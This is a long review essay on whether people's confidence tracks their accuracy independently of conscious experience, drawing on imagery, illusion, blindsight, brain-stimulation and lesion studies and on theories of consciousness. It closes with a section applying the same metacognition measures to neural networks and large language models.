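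Imagining the same stripes made people more willing to say they were present but did not significantly change d′. The effect was small, since the average d′ and criterion in the second experiment correspond to saying "yes" on about 11% of blank trials without imagery and 13% with it. Imagining perpendicular stripes did not significantly shift the criterion, so the effort of imagining something was probably not the cause.

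Dijkstra and colleagues found that when people imagined the stripes, their confidence thresholds moved along with their signal detection criterion for saying "yes". If they had known that imagery made them say "yes" too readily, only the criterion should have moved, leaving them less sure of each "yes" and surer of each "no".

In simulations with a criterion shift of 0.2, about the size of the shift in the first experiment, full insight would put the upper confidence threshold 0.4 units farther from the criterion than the lower one. The estimated difference was −0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.22. This rules out full insight, but people could have allowed for about half of the effect. The raw confidence ratings were less clear. They did not change significantly in the first experiment, and in the second people were more confident in "yes" responses when imagining the same stripes,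 which is the opposite of what would be expected with insight.

Metacognitive efficiency was nevertheless between about 0.45 and 0.6 in every condition of both experiments, with no significant differences. These results are compatible because imagery could add the same amount of evidence to every trial in a block without changing which trials have the strongest evidence. A person could then tell which of her answers are more reliable even if she didn't know that imagination contributed to all of them.

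When asked at the end of the second experiment, people knew that imagery had an effect. They rated the effect of imagining the same stripes at 68 on average, on a scale from 0 (less likely to report stripes) to 100 (more likely), where 50 meant no effect. But people who gave higher ratings had not been significantly more affected by imagery, and their ratings were unrelated to their confidence during the task. They may have worked out the likely effect when asked, without having noticed it on any particular trial.

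It is less certain that people mistook an imagined pattern for a seen one, because they could have just become more willing to say "yes". Dijkstra and colleagues argue that the effect was perceptual because confidence shifted with it. But in the line-length experiment, penalties shifted confidence without changing how long the lines looked, so a shift in confidence is weak evidence that the experience changed.

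Dreams are a more familiar example of not knowing where an experience comes from. Dijkstra and colleagues note that dreamers usually perceive imagined events as real and also believe they are real. In a lucid dream, the events still feel real but the dreamer knows she is dreaming. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some of their sight, also generally know that what they see is not there. These cases suggest that an experience can be vivid whether or not the person knows its source. They aren't evidence about metacognitive sensitivity, because an ordinary dreamer doesn't give a long series of answers that an experimenter can check.

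### Illusory flashes and completed objects

In some illusions, people are less confident in what they misperceive. If a single flash comes with two beeps, people often report two flashes, and if two flashes come with one beep, they sometimes report only one. In *Metacognitive awareness in the sound-induced flash illusion*, Maynes, Faulkner and colleagues (2023) asked 46 students to report the number of flashes and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The students were less confident in mistaken reports of two flashes than in correct ones, and the same was true of reports of one flash. Maynes and colleagues conclude that metacognition can distinguish real from illusory events.

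On the illusion trials alone, however, people were more confident when they were wrong.

| What was presented | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One flash, one beep | 3.42 | 2.17 |
| Two flashes, two beeps | 3.27 | 2.35 |
| One flash, two beeps | 2.65 | 3.06 |
| Two flashes, one beep | 2.84 | 3.13 |

A single signal could produce both results. Suppose positive evidence favours "two flashes", negative evidence favours "one flash", and an observer is sure of her answer when the evidence is more than 1 unit from zero. Two flashes with two beeps produce evidence centred at 1.5, and one flash with two beeps produces evidence centred at 0.5. She will be sure of 74% of her "two" answers when there were two flashes, but of only 45% when there was one. She will correctly answer "one" on 31% of these one-flash trials, and be sure of only 22% of those answers.

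This observer doesn't know which flashes are illusory. She is less confident about them because the evidence for a second flash is weaker. She is more confident when wrong because most of the evidence on illusion trials is misleading. Maynes and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people could distinguish real flashes from illusory ones by how they looked. The volunteers may therefore have used the same number to report different experiences.

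People can also be cautious when the visual system fills in a missing part of an object. Baykan, Mamassian and Schütz (2026), in *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects*, showed people an intact line, a line with a gap, a line whose middle was hidden behind a disc, and an illusory line. The illusory line was the same grey as the background, so it was visible only where its ends crossed two black discs. In the last of three experiments, 55 people judged whether the middle segment continued the line or was at right angles to it. They could see the middle segment only in the intact line, so they were right half the time on the others.

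Participants said that the middle was at right angles on 66% of trials with a gap, but only 34% with the disc and 18% with the illusory line. This suggests that they often perceived the hidden or illusory part as continuous. Yet when they chose which of two answers they trusted more, they did not prefer these lines to the one with a gap. Baykan and colleagues conclude that people knew part of what they perceived was not really visible. People preferred the intact line more than 90% of the time, but this is partly because the researchers had excluded anyone who preferred it on 68% or fewer of the relevant choices.

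People are less cautious when the gap is in the eye itself. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it. Baykan and colleagues reported that people judged a pattern filled in at the blind spot to be more continuous than an identical pattern they could see in full. The centre of the visual field is also blind in very dim light. Gloriani and Schütz (2019) found that people still preferred to judge a pattern there, although they could see a pattern farther out more accurately.

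The blind spot also shows that a clear experience can occur with no metacognitive sensitivity. If a break in a pattern falls entirely within the blind spot, the eye sends the brain the same information as it would for an unbroken pattern. The observer sees an unbroken pattern either way and has no reason to be less confident when she is wrong. But her d′ is also zero, because she has no information about the break. The case therefore does not show that someone can see clearly and fail to monitor information she does have.

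### Magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex

Researchers have looked for that kind of failure by interfering with the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, which many link to metacognition. Rounis and colleagues (2010) briefly showed twenty people a square and a diamond, one on each side of the screen, followed by a mask. Participants said which shape was on which side and labelled the display "clear" or "unclear". The researchers adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. Partway through, they applied rapid magnetic pulses to the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex on both sides, or gave a sham treatment. Meta-d′ minus d′ fell by about 0.4 relative to the sham treatment, while accuracy stayed the same.

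Even if the effect is real, it doesn't show that participants still saw the display normally while losing insight into their accuracy. Their only subjective report was how clear the display was, and the drop in meta-d′ was calculated from those same reports. Rounis and colleagues also told them to use "clear" and "unclear" about equally often, which would have made an overall loss of clarity hard to detect.

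Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) tried to replicate the result in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex...*, but collected confidence ratings instead of clarity ratings. Their first experiment had 90 participants in five groups, including 17 who received the prefrontal stimulation and 18 controls who received pulses to the top of the head. They excluded anyone with a hit rate or false alarm rate below 5% or above 95%, for either the answers or the confidence ratings. At such extremes, a small change in a rate greatly changes d′ and meta-d′. Raising a rate from 97% to 99% changes its z value by 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for a rise from 50% to 52%.

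After these and a few other exclusions, 12 people remained in each of the two groups, and Bor and colleagues found no sign that prefrontal stimulation impaired metacognition. When they put back the people with extreme rates, the difference was significant (one-tailed p = 0.037). But the controls' scores had risen by 0.45, while those of the prefrontal group had fallen by only 0.29. In a second experiment, 17 of 27 people had usable data. After prefrontal stimulation, meta-d′ minus d′ fell by at least about as much as in the original effect in three people and rose by a similarly large amount in four.

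In *On a 'failed' attempt to manipulate visual metacognition...*, Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018) replied with simulations of the first experiment. Excluding people hardly changed the rate of false positives, which was 4.6% without exclusions and 4.8% with them. Bor and colleagues had found an effect that was significant in the full sample but not after exclusions. This pattern appeared in 8.9% of simulated experiments when the effect was real and 2.9% when it was not. Starting from even odds, the probability that the effect is real is therefore 8.9/(8.9 + 2.9), or about 75%.

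In *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the replication team argued that meta-d′ doesn't measure metacognition when rates are extreme, so those data had to be excluded regardless of the effect on false positives. They also reanalysed the full sample with two other ways of estimating meta-d′ and found no significant effect with either (p = 0.66 and p = 0.65). The significant result therefore depended on one method of estimation. They added that prefrontal stimulation had improved metacognition in another experiment, by Rahnev and colleagues.

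The 75% figure is not persuasive, because it relies on that fragile result as evidence for the effect. But the replication is not strong evidence against the effect either. In the simulations by Ruby and colleagues, experiments with exclusions missed a real effect 59% of the time, and correctly found nothing 95% of the time when there was none. A null result therefore lowers the probability of a real effect only from 50% to about 38%. The second experiment, which had even less chance of detecting an effect, lowers it to about 32%. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (2020), which used brain scans to aim the pulses more precisely, concludes that the region does contribute to metacognition, so the question remains open.

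### Patients with prefrontal damage

Damage to the prefrontal cortex provides clearer evidence. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients who had lost tissue near the front of the prefrontal cortex in surgery for tumours or epilepsy. They compared these patients with 11 who had temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In each of 200 trials, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, said which contained more dots, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In a second task, also of 200 trials, they chose which of two words they had memorized earlier.

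| | Prefrontal damage | Temporal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about dots | 66% | 66% | 65% |
| Average confidence about dots | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Metacognitive efficiency for dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Metacognitive efficiency for words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The prefrontal patients were as accurate about the dots as the other groups and no more confident, but their metacognitive efficiency was about half that of the other groups. Their efficiency was normal for words, so they evidently understood how to use the confidence scale.

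These patients are the best candidates for clear experience with poor insight, because bright dots shown for 0.7 seconds are easy to see. But they could have seen the dots clearly without clearly seeing which circle had more. Fleming and colleagues collected confidence ratings but no visibility ratings, so their data can't rule out that the difference between the circles looked less clear to the patients than to healthy people. Bor and colleagues note that studies of prefrontal and parietal damage tend to find only subtle impairments in conscious detection, which makes a large loss of visual experience unlikely.

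The patients still had some insight, though it was reduced. Their efficiency scores averaged 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.28. For seven people, that gives a standard error of about 0.11, so the average is well above zero. The individual scores are rough, because 66% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8, below the minimum of 1 that Rahnev recommends for this ratio.

None of these experiments found someone who saw clearly and had useful information about the right answer but had no metacognitive sensitivity. People's confidence still partly tracked their accuracy for peripheral scenes, fading letters and circles of dots. In a stronger test, prefrontal patients would rate how clearly they saw the difference between the circles, as well as their confidence. A patient with normal clarity ratings and a d′ above 1, but a meta-d′ near zero over several hundred trials, would be a convincing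 case.

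## What the dissociations show about the function of consciousness

The experiments have produced partial dissociations in both directions. When healthy people say they did not see a digit, they can still judge slightly better than chance whether their answer about it was correct. Patients with prefrontal damage are poor at judging whether their answers are correct, even about dots that were easy to see. Drawing conclusions from either result about what consciousness is for requires further assumptions, and much of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

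### From a dissociation to a function

One good case of each dissociation would show that monitoring doesn't always require experience of the thing judged and that experience doesn't always lead to monitoring.

Even both dissociations together would not prove that experience and monitoring have separate mechanisms, although neuropsychologists often infer separate mechanisms from pairs of patients with opposite losses. *Working Memory and Consciousness* discusses an experiment by Bona and colleagues in which volunteers remembered the tilt of some stripes while masked distractors appeared. Their memory for the tilt was worse only when the distractors had a very different tilt, whether or not they saw the distractors. Their ratings of how they had experienced the original stripes fell when the distractors were invisible, regardless of the distractors' tilt. The finding led to a proposal that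 the brain keeps a separate "conscious copy" of what it remembers. A simpler explanation is that there is one memory with both a tilt and a vividness, and either can change without the other.

Even if monitoring can occur without experience, experience might still improve it, just as people can multiply large numbers in their heads but do it better on paper. Participants in the masked-digit experiment judged the accuracy of their answers far better when they saw the digit, but this doesn't show that experience helped, because they also had much better information about those digits. To isolate the effect of experience, an experiment must vary awareness while holding the information constant. The comparison of GY's bets in his sighted and blind fields comes closest to such a test of monitoring.

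*Working Memory and Consciousness* also distinguishes whether working memory can hold information that a person never consciously perceived from whether a person can work on information unconsciously, even if she consciously perceived it. The same distinction applies to monitoring. Participants who denied seeing the digits were judging answers about unseen information, but they did so deliberately, because the experimenters had told them to guess whether they were right. In the letter-string experiments, any unconscious evaluation concerned strings that participants could clearly see. Neither result shows someone unconsciously monitoring information she didn't consciously perceive.

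### Conscious inessentialism

The philosopher Owen Flanagan gave the name "conscious inessentialism" to a much broader claim, though one only about what is possible. It holds that for any intelligent activity, even one humans perform consciously, something could in principle perform it without conscious experience.

Unconscious monitoring in humans would support one instance of conscious inessentialism, the claim that any intelligent activity could be done without consciousness. The support would be strong, since whatever people actually do is possible. But it would be little evidence that people could plan a journey or follow an argument unconsciously, because these activities may need things that a rough judgment of one's own accuracy doesn't. The participants were also awake. They saw the mask, understood the instructions and felt the key under their finger, so at most they monitored their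 answers without experiencing one stimulus. Conscious inessentialism requires that monitoring could go on with no experience at all. A computer program that estimates its own accuracy might be a better example, but only if it has no experience.

A failure to find unconscious monitoring in humans wouldn't refute the claim either. Human brains may have evolved so that monitoring depends on experience, even if some other system could monitor without it.

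Conscious inessentialism also does not imply epiphenomenalism, the view that experience does nothing. Bats fly without feathers, so feathers are inessential to flight, but a bird that loses its flight feathers can't fly. Experience could be important to human self-monitoring in the same way. Proving that something else could monitor itself without experience would not show what experience does in people, so that question needs evidence about how people work.

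### Single-channel, dual-channel and hierarchical models

In 2016 Maniscalco and Lau tried to get such evidence by comparing models of how people produce answers and visibility ratings. They repeated the masking experiment behind relative blindsight, in which people identify shapes equally well at two delays but report different visibility. How well the ratings predicted accuracy also differed between the delays, even when performance was equal. Maniscalco and Lau fitted three families of models to these results.

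In a single-channel model, the answer and the rating come from the same evidence. It can easily explain a difference in average visibility, because more flashes exceed the threshold for "seen" when both the signals and the noise are larger. But this increase doesn't change how well the ratings predict accuracy, so it can't explain the other result.

A dual-channel model has two independent streams of evidence, and only one of them affects the visibility rating. Suppose that at one delay the stream behind the rating has a d′ of 1 and the other has a d′ of 0. At the other delay, the stream behind the rating has a d′ of 0.6 and the other has a d′ of 0.8. An observer who combines them as well as possible has a d′ of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so she answers equally well at both delays. But at the second delay, her visibility rating doesn't reflect most of the information she uses to answer. This produces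 both dissociations, but only because one stream gains just enough to make up for what the other loses.

In a hierarchical model, an early stage produces the evidence for the answer, and a later stage rates the quality of that evidence. Extra noise at the later stage makes the ratings a poorer guide to accuracy, and a stricter threshold there makes "seen" reports rarer. Neither change affects the answers, so performance stays equal without any coincidence. Maniscalco and Lau found that hierarchical models fitted best after they adjusted for each model's complexity.

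This counts against treating awareness reports as a simple readout of the evidence behind the answer, at least in this masking task. It is also an example of performance and reports dissociating without two independent streams. But the models describe how people arrive at a rating, so someone who thinks experience arises at the early stage can still accept that reports about it come from a later one. Rausch and colleagues have since found that visibility ratings depend partly on stimulus features that are irrelevant to the answer, so a later stage that rates only the evidence for the answer would not fully explain those ratings.

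### How the theories read the evidence

Theories of consciousness differ on how monitoring relates to experience, and few predict that the two always occur together.

Higher-order theories start from the idea that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, calls this awareness "plainly different" from self-monitoring. A person can be aware of a thought without being able to assess it, and can unconsciously monitor thoughts she isn't aware of. In Rosenthal's example, someone gives up on a problem and later the solution suddenly comes to mind. Rosenthal argues that unconscious thinking must have led to the solution, and that something must have monitored the steps for relevance. The example is only suggestive, because an unconscious search might reach the solution by chance, without each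 step being monitored.

On this view, neither dissociation is surprising. Rosenthal goes further and claims that higher-order theories readily explain cases like blindsight, where awareness and performance diverge, and that it is unclear how any other theory could. The second claim is too strong, because a global workspace theorist can say that in blindsight, visual information guides an answer without becoming widely available in the brain.

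Higher-order theory also changes what counts as a measurement error. Suppose an observer has good visual information but is too reluctant to conclude that she sees anything. We would normally say that her reports are biased and underestimate her awareness. Dienes points out that if the bias affects the higher-order thought itself, and not just what she says, then on this theory she isn't conscious of the stimulus and her report is correct.

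Fleming's *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* develops a related idea in terms of predictive processing. The brain infers what is in front of it, such as a circle or a square, and separately infers whether it is aware of anything. Unaware states are much alike, whereas aware states differ depending on what is perceived. This may be one reason people often have less insight into their reports that nothing was there.

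On Lau's reality-monitoring view, an experience occurs when the brain automatically judges that activity in its sensory areas reflects the outside world. In blindsight, the signal can guide a guess but fails this check, which fits Ko and Lau's proposal that the brain still uses a criterion set before the injury. The results from the prefrontal patients are also compatible with the view, because a brain can correctly register that the dots are real and still be poor at judging which circle has more. However, scores for confidence in an answer can't directly test the view. A direct test would need a measure of the reality check that doesn't rely on reports of experience.

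Global workspace theory ties consciousness to the wide availability of information for reasoning, memory and report. In 2017, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed treating this availability and self-monitoring as largely independent dimensions of consciousness. Their example of monitoring without availability is typists who slow down after a mistake they haven't consciously noticed. They also cite early brain responses to unnoticed errors, though this evidence is disputed. Their example of the reverse is a false memory, which a person can recall and report without an accurate sense of how reliable it is.

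Both dissociations are expected under this scheme, but partly by definition. Monitoring counts as a kind of consciousness, so typists who slow down are conscious of their mistakes in one sense and not in another. This leaves open whether the typists *experienced* anything. Charles and colleagues' proposal of two ways of monitoring is easier to test, since it predicts what people should be able to do with and without awareness of the stimulus. Some workspace theorists also hold that everything in the workspace carries a confidence rating, because the brain needs one to combine information from different sources. The prefrontal patients don't refute this, since the claim doesn't require the ratings to be accurate.

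First-order theories explain experience without appealing to awareness of one's own mental states. Some identify experience with activity in sensory areas, and their defenders often hold that people experience more than they can report. These defenders can interpret the experiment with fading letters as a case where people had rich experience but judged it poorly. Unconscious monitoring is also compatible with first-order theories, because they don't treat monitoring as the source of experience. *Working Memory and Consciousness* makes a similar point about integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system integrates information. That theory gives no reason to expect that working memory can use only conscious information.

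The dissociations therefore do little to help us choose between these theories. They count mainly against the view that judging one's own answers accurately is the same thing as conscious perception, and against the common practice of using one to measure the other.

### Confidence as a marker of consciousness

Rosenthal (2019), in *Consciousness and confidence*, objects to that practice. In unusual cases, people can be confident even when their perception is wholly unconscious, and Rosenthal's theory ties consciousness to what people report, not to how sure they are.

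In *Confidence Tracks Consciousness*, Morales and Lau agree that confidence and consciousness aren't identical but defend confidence as a practical measure. People interpret "I saw something" in different ways, whereas confidence has a definite meaning, the probability of being right. Experimenters can score it, give feedback on it, compare it between vision and memory, and train animals to express it. They add that confidence and visibility ratings usually give similar results and involve overlapping areas of the prefrontal cortex.

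Rosenthal cited a study by Li and colleagues in which brain activity related to awareness lasted longer than activity related to confidence. Morales and Lau reply that the participants rated confidence in their awareness report, not in their answer about the stimulus. The study also compared correct answers on aware and unaware trials, but this doesn't match performance because the proportion of lucky guesses can differ. Suppose people either know the answer or guess between two options. If they are right 90% of the time when aware and 60% when unaware, lucky guesses make up one in nine of their correct answers on aware trials and two in three on unaware trials.

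Morales and Lau also offer a reason why experience might improve monitoring. Digits can be placed on a map so that those people easily confuse are close together, with 5 near 3 but far from 1. Someone who thinks she saw a 5 should be less sure if the alternative was 3 than if it was 1. If the distance from 5 to 3 corresponds to a d′ of 1, and the distance from 5 to 1 to a d′ of 3, she should on average be 69% sure in the first case and 93% sure in the second. Morales and Lau suggest that consciously seeing a 5 partly consists in grasping where it lies on this map, so the experience gives her information she can use to judge her answer.

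The argument shows why knowing the distances would help, but not why the knowledge has to be conscious. An unconscious process with the same map could produce the same percentages. Morales and Lau explicitly assume that conscious perception supplies the map. They differ from Rosenthal, who thinks that people are aware of these similarities only roughly and that being conscious doesn't make a mental state more useful.

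Morales and Lau base their conclusion that consciousness improves metacognition on evidence from GY. In the experiment with matched accuracy, he could bet 50 cents on his own answer or on a coin flip, and his choices tracked his accuracy much better in the sighted field than in the blind field. This is the right kind of comparison, but GY's injury could have degraded his awareness and his metacognition separately, in which case both would have declined even if neither depended on the other.

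The objection that Morales and Lau themselves take most seriously is that confidence can come from knowledge that has nothing to do with perception. If 70% of the stimuli are of type A, someone with her eyes closed can answer "A" every time and be fairly confident. This example affects only her average confidence, because she would be equally confident in her right and wrong answers. The objection is more damaging if a cue before each flash predicts the tilt, and the observer knows that the cue is 90% reliable on half of the flashes and 60% reliable on the rest. With her eyes closed, she can follow the cue and be right 75% of the time. If she says "sure" only after the reliable cue, she will be sure of 60% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones. She would have good metacognitive sensitivity about stripes she never looked at. Experimenters can leave out such cues, but they can't so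 easily rule out habits and hunches that have the same effect.

In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel gives a more elaborate defence, arguing that the marker of conscious perception should be metacognitive efficiency. Michel rejects the "naive view" that high confidence means conscious and low confidence means unconscious, because an experimenter could then make perception count as unconscious by paying people to answer "guess". In the ideal case where people used all of their conscious information perfectly and none of their unconscious information when judging their answers, an efficiency of 0.7 would mean that conscious perception accounted for 70% of their sensitivity to the stimulus.

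In practice, unconscious perception isn't the only thing that lowers metacognitive efficiency, but Michel distinguishes between an inaccurate measure and one that measures the wrong thing. A thermometer that always reads 14 degrees too high still measures temperature. Similarly, efficiency can measure consciousness as long as unconscious perception is one of the things that lower it. Researchers can then try to remove the other causes or keep them equal between conditions.

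Michel's main evidence is an experiment by Vlassova and colleagues in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Beforehand, bright moving dots shown to one eye hid fainter dots shown to the other. People were at chance when asked whether the hidden dots moved together. When the hidden motion matched the cloud's, people judged the cloud's direction more accurately, but their confidence and their meta-d′ did not change. The information that improved their judgments apparently didn't affect their confidence, which shows that one kind of unconscious signal can bypass metacognition. The experiment can't show that all unconscious signals do, but Michel's argument doesn't require that.

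The two most awkward results for Michel are those on unseen digits and on the tilt of stripes. Michel attributes the digit result to strict standards for "seen" and to people changing their minds after a hurried answer. The lowest option on the confidence scale was "error", so people may have used it to report second thoughts. Michel predicts that the effect would shrink greatly if people gave their answer and their confidence together, with "guess" as the lowest option. Michel attributes the tilt result to the instructions. Jachs and colleagues told people to use the whole confidence scale equally on aware and unaware trials, so "sure" after an unaware trial could mean no more confidence than "guess" after an aware one. This would make insight look similar in both kinds of trial. Both explanations are good because new experiments could test them.

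But when confidence and visibility reports disagree, Michel has no independent measure to choose between them. GY's case supports using confidence only if we accept that he was unaware in his blind field, and we know that largely from what he said. So Michel can't dismiss what people say about unseen digits just because their confidence tracked their accuracy. That would settle the question in advance through the choice of measure, as the zero-correlation criterion does.

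Measured metacognitive efficiency tends to fall when people become more cautious with their confidence ratings, and masking a stimulus makes most people more cautious. Perception in a masked condition could therefore seem less conscious for that reason alone. Michel accepts that this is a serious problem with no solution yet. GY's matched experiment largely avoids it, since he bet high equally often in both fields.

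### Testing whether higher confidence improves memory

If awareness is useful, people should do better on tasks when they are more aware of the stimuli, even if they can discriminate the stimuli no more accurately. Samaha and colleagues tested this prediction in 2016 using working memory, which many theorists think requires consciousness.

The experimenters set out to change confidence without changing accuracy. Fifteen volunteers saw stripes tilted left or right for 33 milliseconds among random black and white dots. In one condition, the experimenters halved the contrast of both the stripes and the dots. This kept the ratio of signal to noise the same, and people's ability to tell the tilts apart depends on that ratio. Their confidence depends more on the strength of the evidence for the answer they chose. As expected, they were more confident with the high-contrast patterns (p = 0.008),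 while d′, a measure of how well they told the tilts apart, did not differ reliably. The Bayes factor favoured no difference by about nine to one. Samaha and Denison (2022) describe the same separation when people estimate a tilt instead of choosing between two.

In the memory task, volunteers saw one or three of these patterns, waited seven seconds, and said whether a clearly visible pattern matched the one that had been in the same place. With one pattern to remember, d′ was 1.32 at high contrast and 1.33 at low contrast, and the Bayes factor favoured no difference by ten to one. With three patterns, the evidence for no difference was much weaker, at about two to one. Higher confidence in perceiving the stripes apparently did not help people remember them.

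The experiment is better controlled than a comparison of "seen" and "unseen" trials, because it doesn't rely on anyone being completely unaware. But people's confidence in the memory task hardly differed between high and low contrast (2.67 and 2.62 out of 4 with one pattern), which leaves an important gap. Samaha and colleagues think people judge memories differently from perceptions, which is plausible, but we still have to assume that the patterns felt different when people stored them, as they had in the other task.

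The result's implications for awareness depend on whether confidence is a reliable guide to consciousness. If Rosenthal is right that it isn't, participants may have been equally conscious of both kinds of pattern, and there was no reason to expect a difference in memory. Morales and Lau have more reason to take the result as evidence that greater awareness didn't improve memory. The implications of Michel's position are less clear, because the experiment changed average confidence and metacognitive efficiency was not reported. Michel does allow that some shifts in average confidence may reflect changes in experience.

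The result also comes from comparing more awareness with less. Volunteers could presumably see something of the stripes in both conditions, so memory might require some minimum of awareness even if any more makes no difference. The task also only required them to hold a tilt in mind. Samaha and colleagues suggest that awareness might matter when people have to rearrange what they remember, which relies more on the frontal cortex. They cite an experiment in which remembering letters interfered with people's insight into their performance on a visual task only when they also had to put the letters in alphabetical order.

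### What remains for consciousness to do

Better monitoring may still be a function of consciousness. GY's bets are consistent with this, and so is the near certainty with which people recognize errors about digits they see. But other factors may explain the difference in each case, such as the kind of damage to GY's brain or the strength of the information about the digit. Raising confidence alone doesn't seem to help people much. Besides the result on memory, Samaha and colleagues cite an experiment by Koizumi and colleagues in which higher confidence did not help people prepare for a task or hold back a response.

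Consciousness might also justify beliefs. Some philosophers argue that a person has good reason to believe there is a square in front of her because she consciously sees one, and that unconscious perception gives her less reason or none. If people are more confident when their beliefs are better justified, they should be more confident when they perceive something consciously. Michel mentions this argument but doubts it because of a case described by Jacob Berger and colleagues. A person in a crowded place suddenly feels watched, looks up and meets someone's eyes. She may have unconsciously seen the stranger looking at her, and that seems a reasonable basis for believing she was being watched.

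A more promising possibility is that experience leads people to use information without being told to. GY judges movement in his blind field well when asked but, according to Phillips, doesn't use that field in everyday life. Likewise, most people in the masked-digit pilot study didn't try to distinguish between their right and wrong answers about unseen digits. In both cases, people seem to have left useful information unused when they weren't prompted, perhaps because they had no experience of the stimulus, or because the information was too weak or unfamiliar to rely on.

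## Self-monitoring in neural networks and language models

Some computer programs estimate their own accuracy, and researchers have tested several of them with the same measures they use on people.

### A network with simulated blindsight

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to classify pictures, such as handwritten digits, and to estimate the probability that each classification was correct. The networks passed each picture through a series of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. The last shared layer fed two outputs, one for the classification and one for the confidence. During training, the target for the confidence output was 1 when the classification was correct and 0 when it was wrong.

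The networks developed human biases that nobody had deliberately built in. When the researchers raised the signal and the noise in a picture together, accuracy stayed the same but confidence rose, much as Samaha and colleagues found in people. The bias came from the training pictures, which varied in contrast. Answers about high-contrast pictures are usually right, so contrast is a sensible cue to accuracy, even though it misleads in this test. The bias was about five times as large when only contrast varied during training, and it reversed when only noise varied.

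The networks also reproduced a dissociation between d′ and meta-d′, the d′ that would explain the confidence ratings. Webb and colleagues had them distinguish two digits, keeping one at a fixed contrast and gradually raising the contrast of the other. As d′ rose, meta-d′ fell for answers that named the fixed-contrast digit, as it does in people. Yet the answer and the confidence rating relied on nearly the same internal number, whose sign determined the answer and whose distance from zero determined the confidence. This dissociation therefore does not require separate streams of evidence.

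To imitate damage to the primary visual cortex, Webb and colleagues reduced activity in the first layer of the trained networks to a hundredth of its normal level. In undamaged networks, d′ and meta-d′ were about equal. The damaged networks still classified well, with a high d′, but their meta-d′ fell to about zero. The researchers set new confidence thresholds for the damaged networks, so the drop wasn't simply due to every rating falling below an old threshold.

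Shrinking a single evidence signal would not lower meta-d′ if the thresholds were reset, because the strongest evidence would still be the strongest. A likelier explanation is that the later layers had learned to calculate confidence from signals of normal size and could not do so from tiny ones. This resembles Ko and Lau's proposal that the brain of a blindsight patient keeps using a criterion from before the injury, except that here the whole method of calculating confidence would be out of date.

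The simulation shows that one kind of early-stage damage can ruin confidence but spare performance, without damaging the confidence output. It is weaker evidence about what happened in GY, whose insight in the blind field was probably above zero. Webb and colleagues note that their model can produce that result too, but neither finding is a strong test of a model that can fit either one. The model also failed to reproduce the results from prefrontal patients, who were as accurate as healthy people but had poorer insight. Simulated damage to the last shared layer did not selectively impair confidence.

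These results are not evidence about experience. GY reported awareness far less often in his blind field than in his sighted one, but the network has no output that corresponds to such a report. The loss of meta-d′ would indicate a loss of experience only if the undamaged network had experience, and the simulation doesn't test whether it did.

### Two kinds of confidence in a language model

A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text. It produces an answer in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can measure confidence by the probability of the chosen answer, which comes from the same calculation that selects the answer. They can also ask the model how confident it is, and it will generate more text in reply, such as a number or the phrase "almost certain".

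In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions: answers to which the models assigned a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, report that later training on human feedback worsened GPT-4's calibration, and that stated confidence is mostly too high.

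A badly calibrated model can still have good metacognitive sensitivity. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that GPT-5.2 was overconfident. Its most common confidence rating was 95 out of 100, but only 85% of the answers it rated 95 were correct. Its ratings were still informative, since a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time, counting ties as half.

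### Metacognitive efficiency in language models

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested three models on tasks with two possible answers, the kind meta-d′ was designed for. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model completed at least 10,000 trials per task. The table gives metacognitive efficiency, with d′ in brackets.

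| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (3.24) | 0.69 (3.24) | 0.90 (3.27) |
| Spoken or written | 0.87 (2.31) | 0.65 (2.52) | 0.77 (2.30) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (2.84) | 0.71 (1.26) | 0.69 (1.24) |

Every value is reliably below 1, so the ratings never reflected all the information behind the answers. But GPT-5's scores are close to the 0.88 that Fleming and colleagues found when healthy people judged circles of dots, and well above the 0.46 they found for prefrontal patients. Although the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, a rough one shows that a language model's stated confidence can contain a great deal of information about its accuracy.

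Correcting for task performance matters as much with language models as with people. DeepSeek's ratings on the first task separated right from wrong answers better than Mistral's on the second, with areas under the type-2 curve of 0.80 and 0.67. But DeepSeek's metacognitive efficiency was lower (0.69 against 0.77) because its task was easier.

Most questions people ask language models don't have two fixed answers. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), some researchers convert multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones to calculate meta-d′. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) warns against instead treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio will be close to 1 almost regardless of how good the model's insight is.

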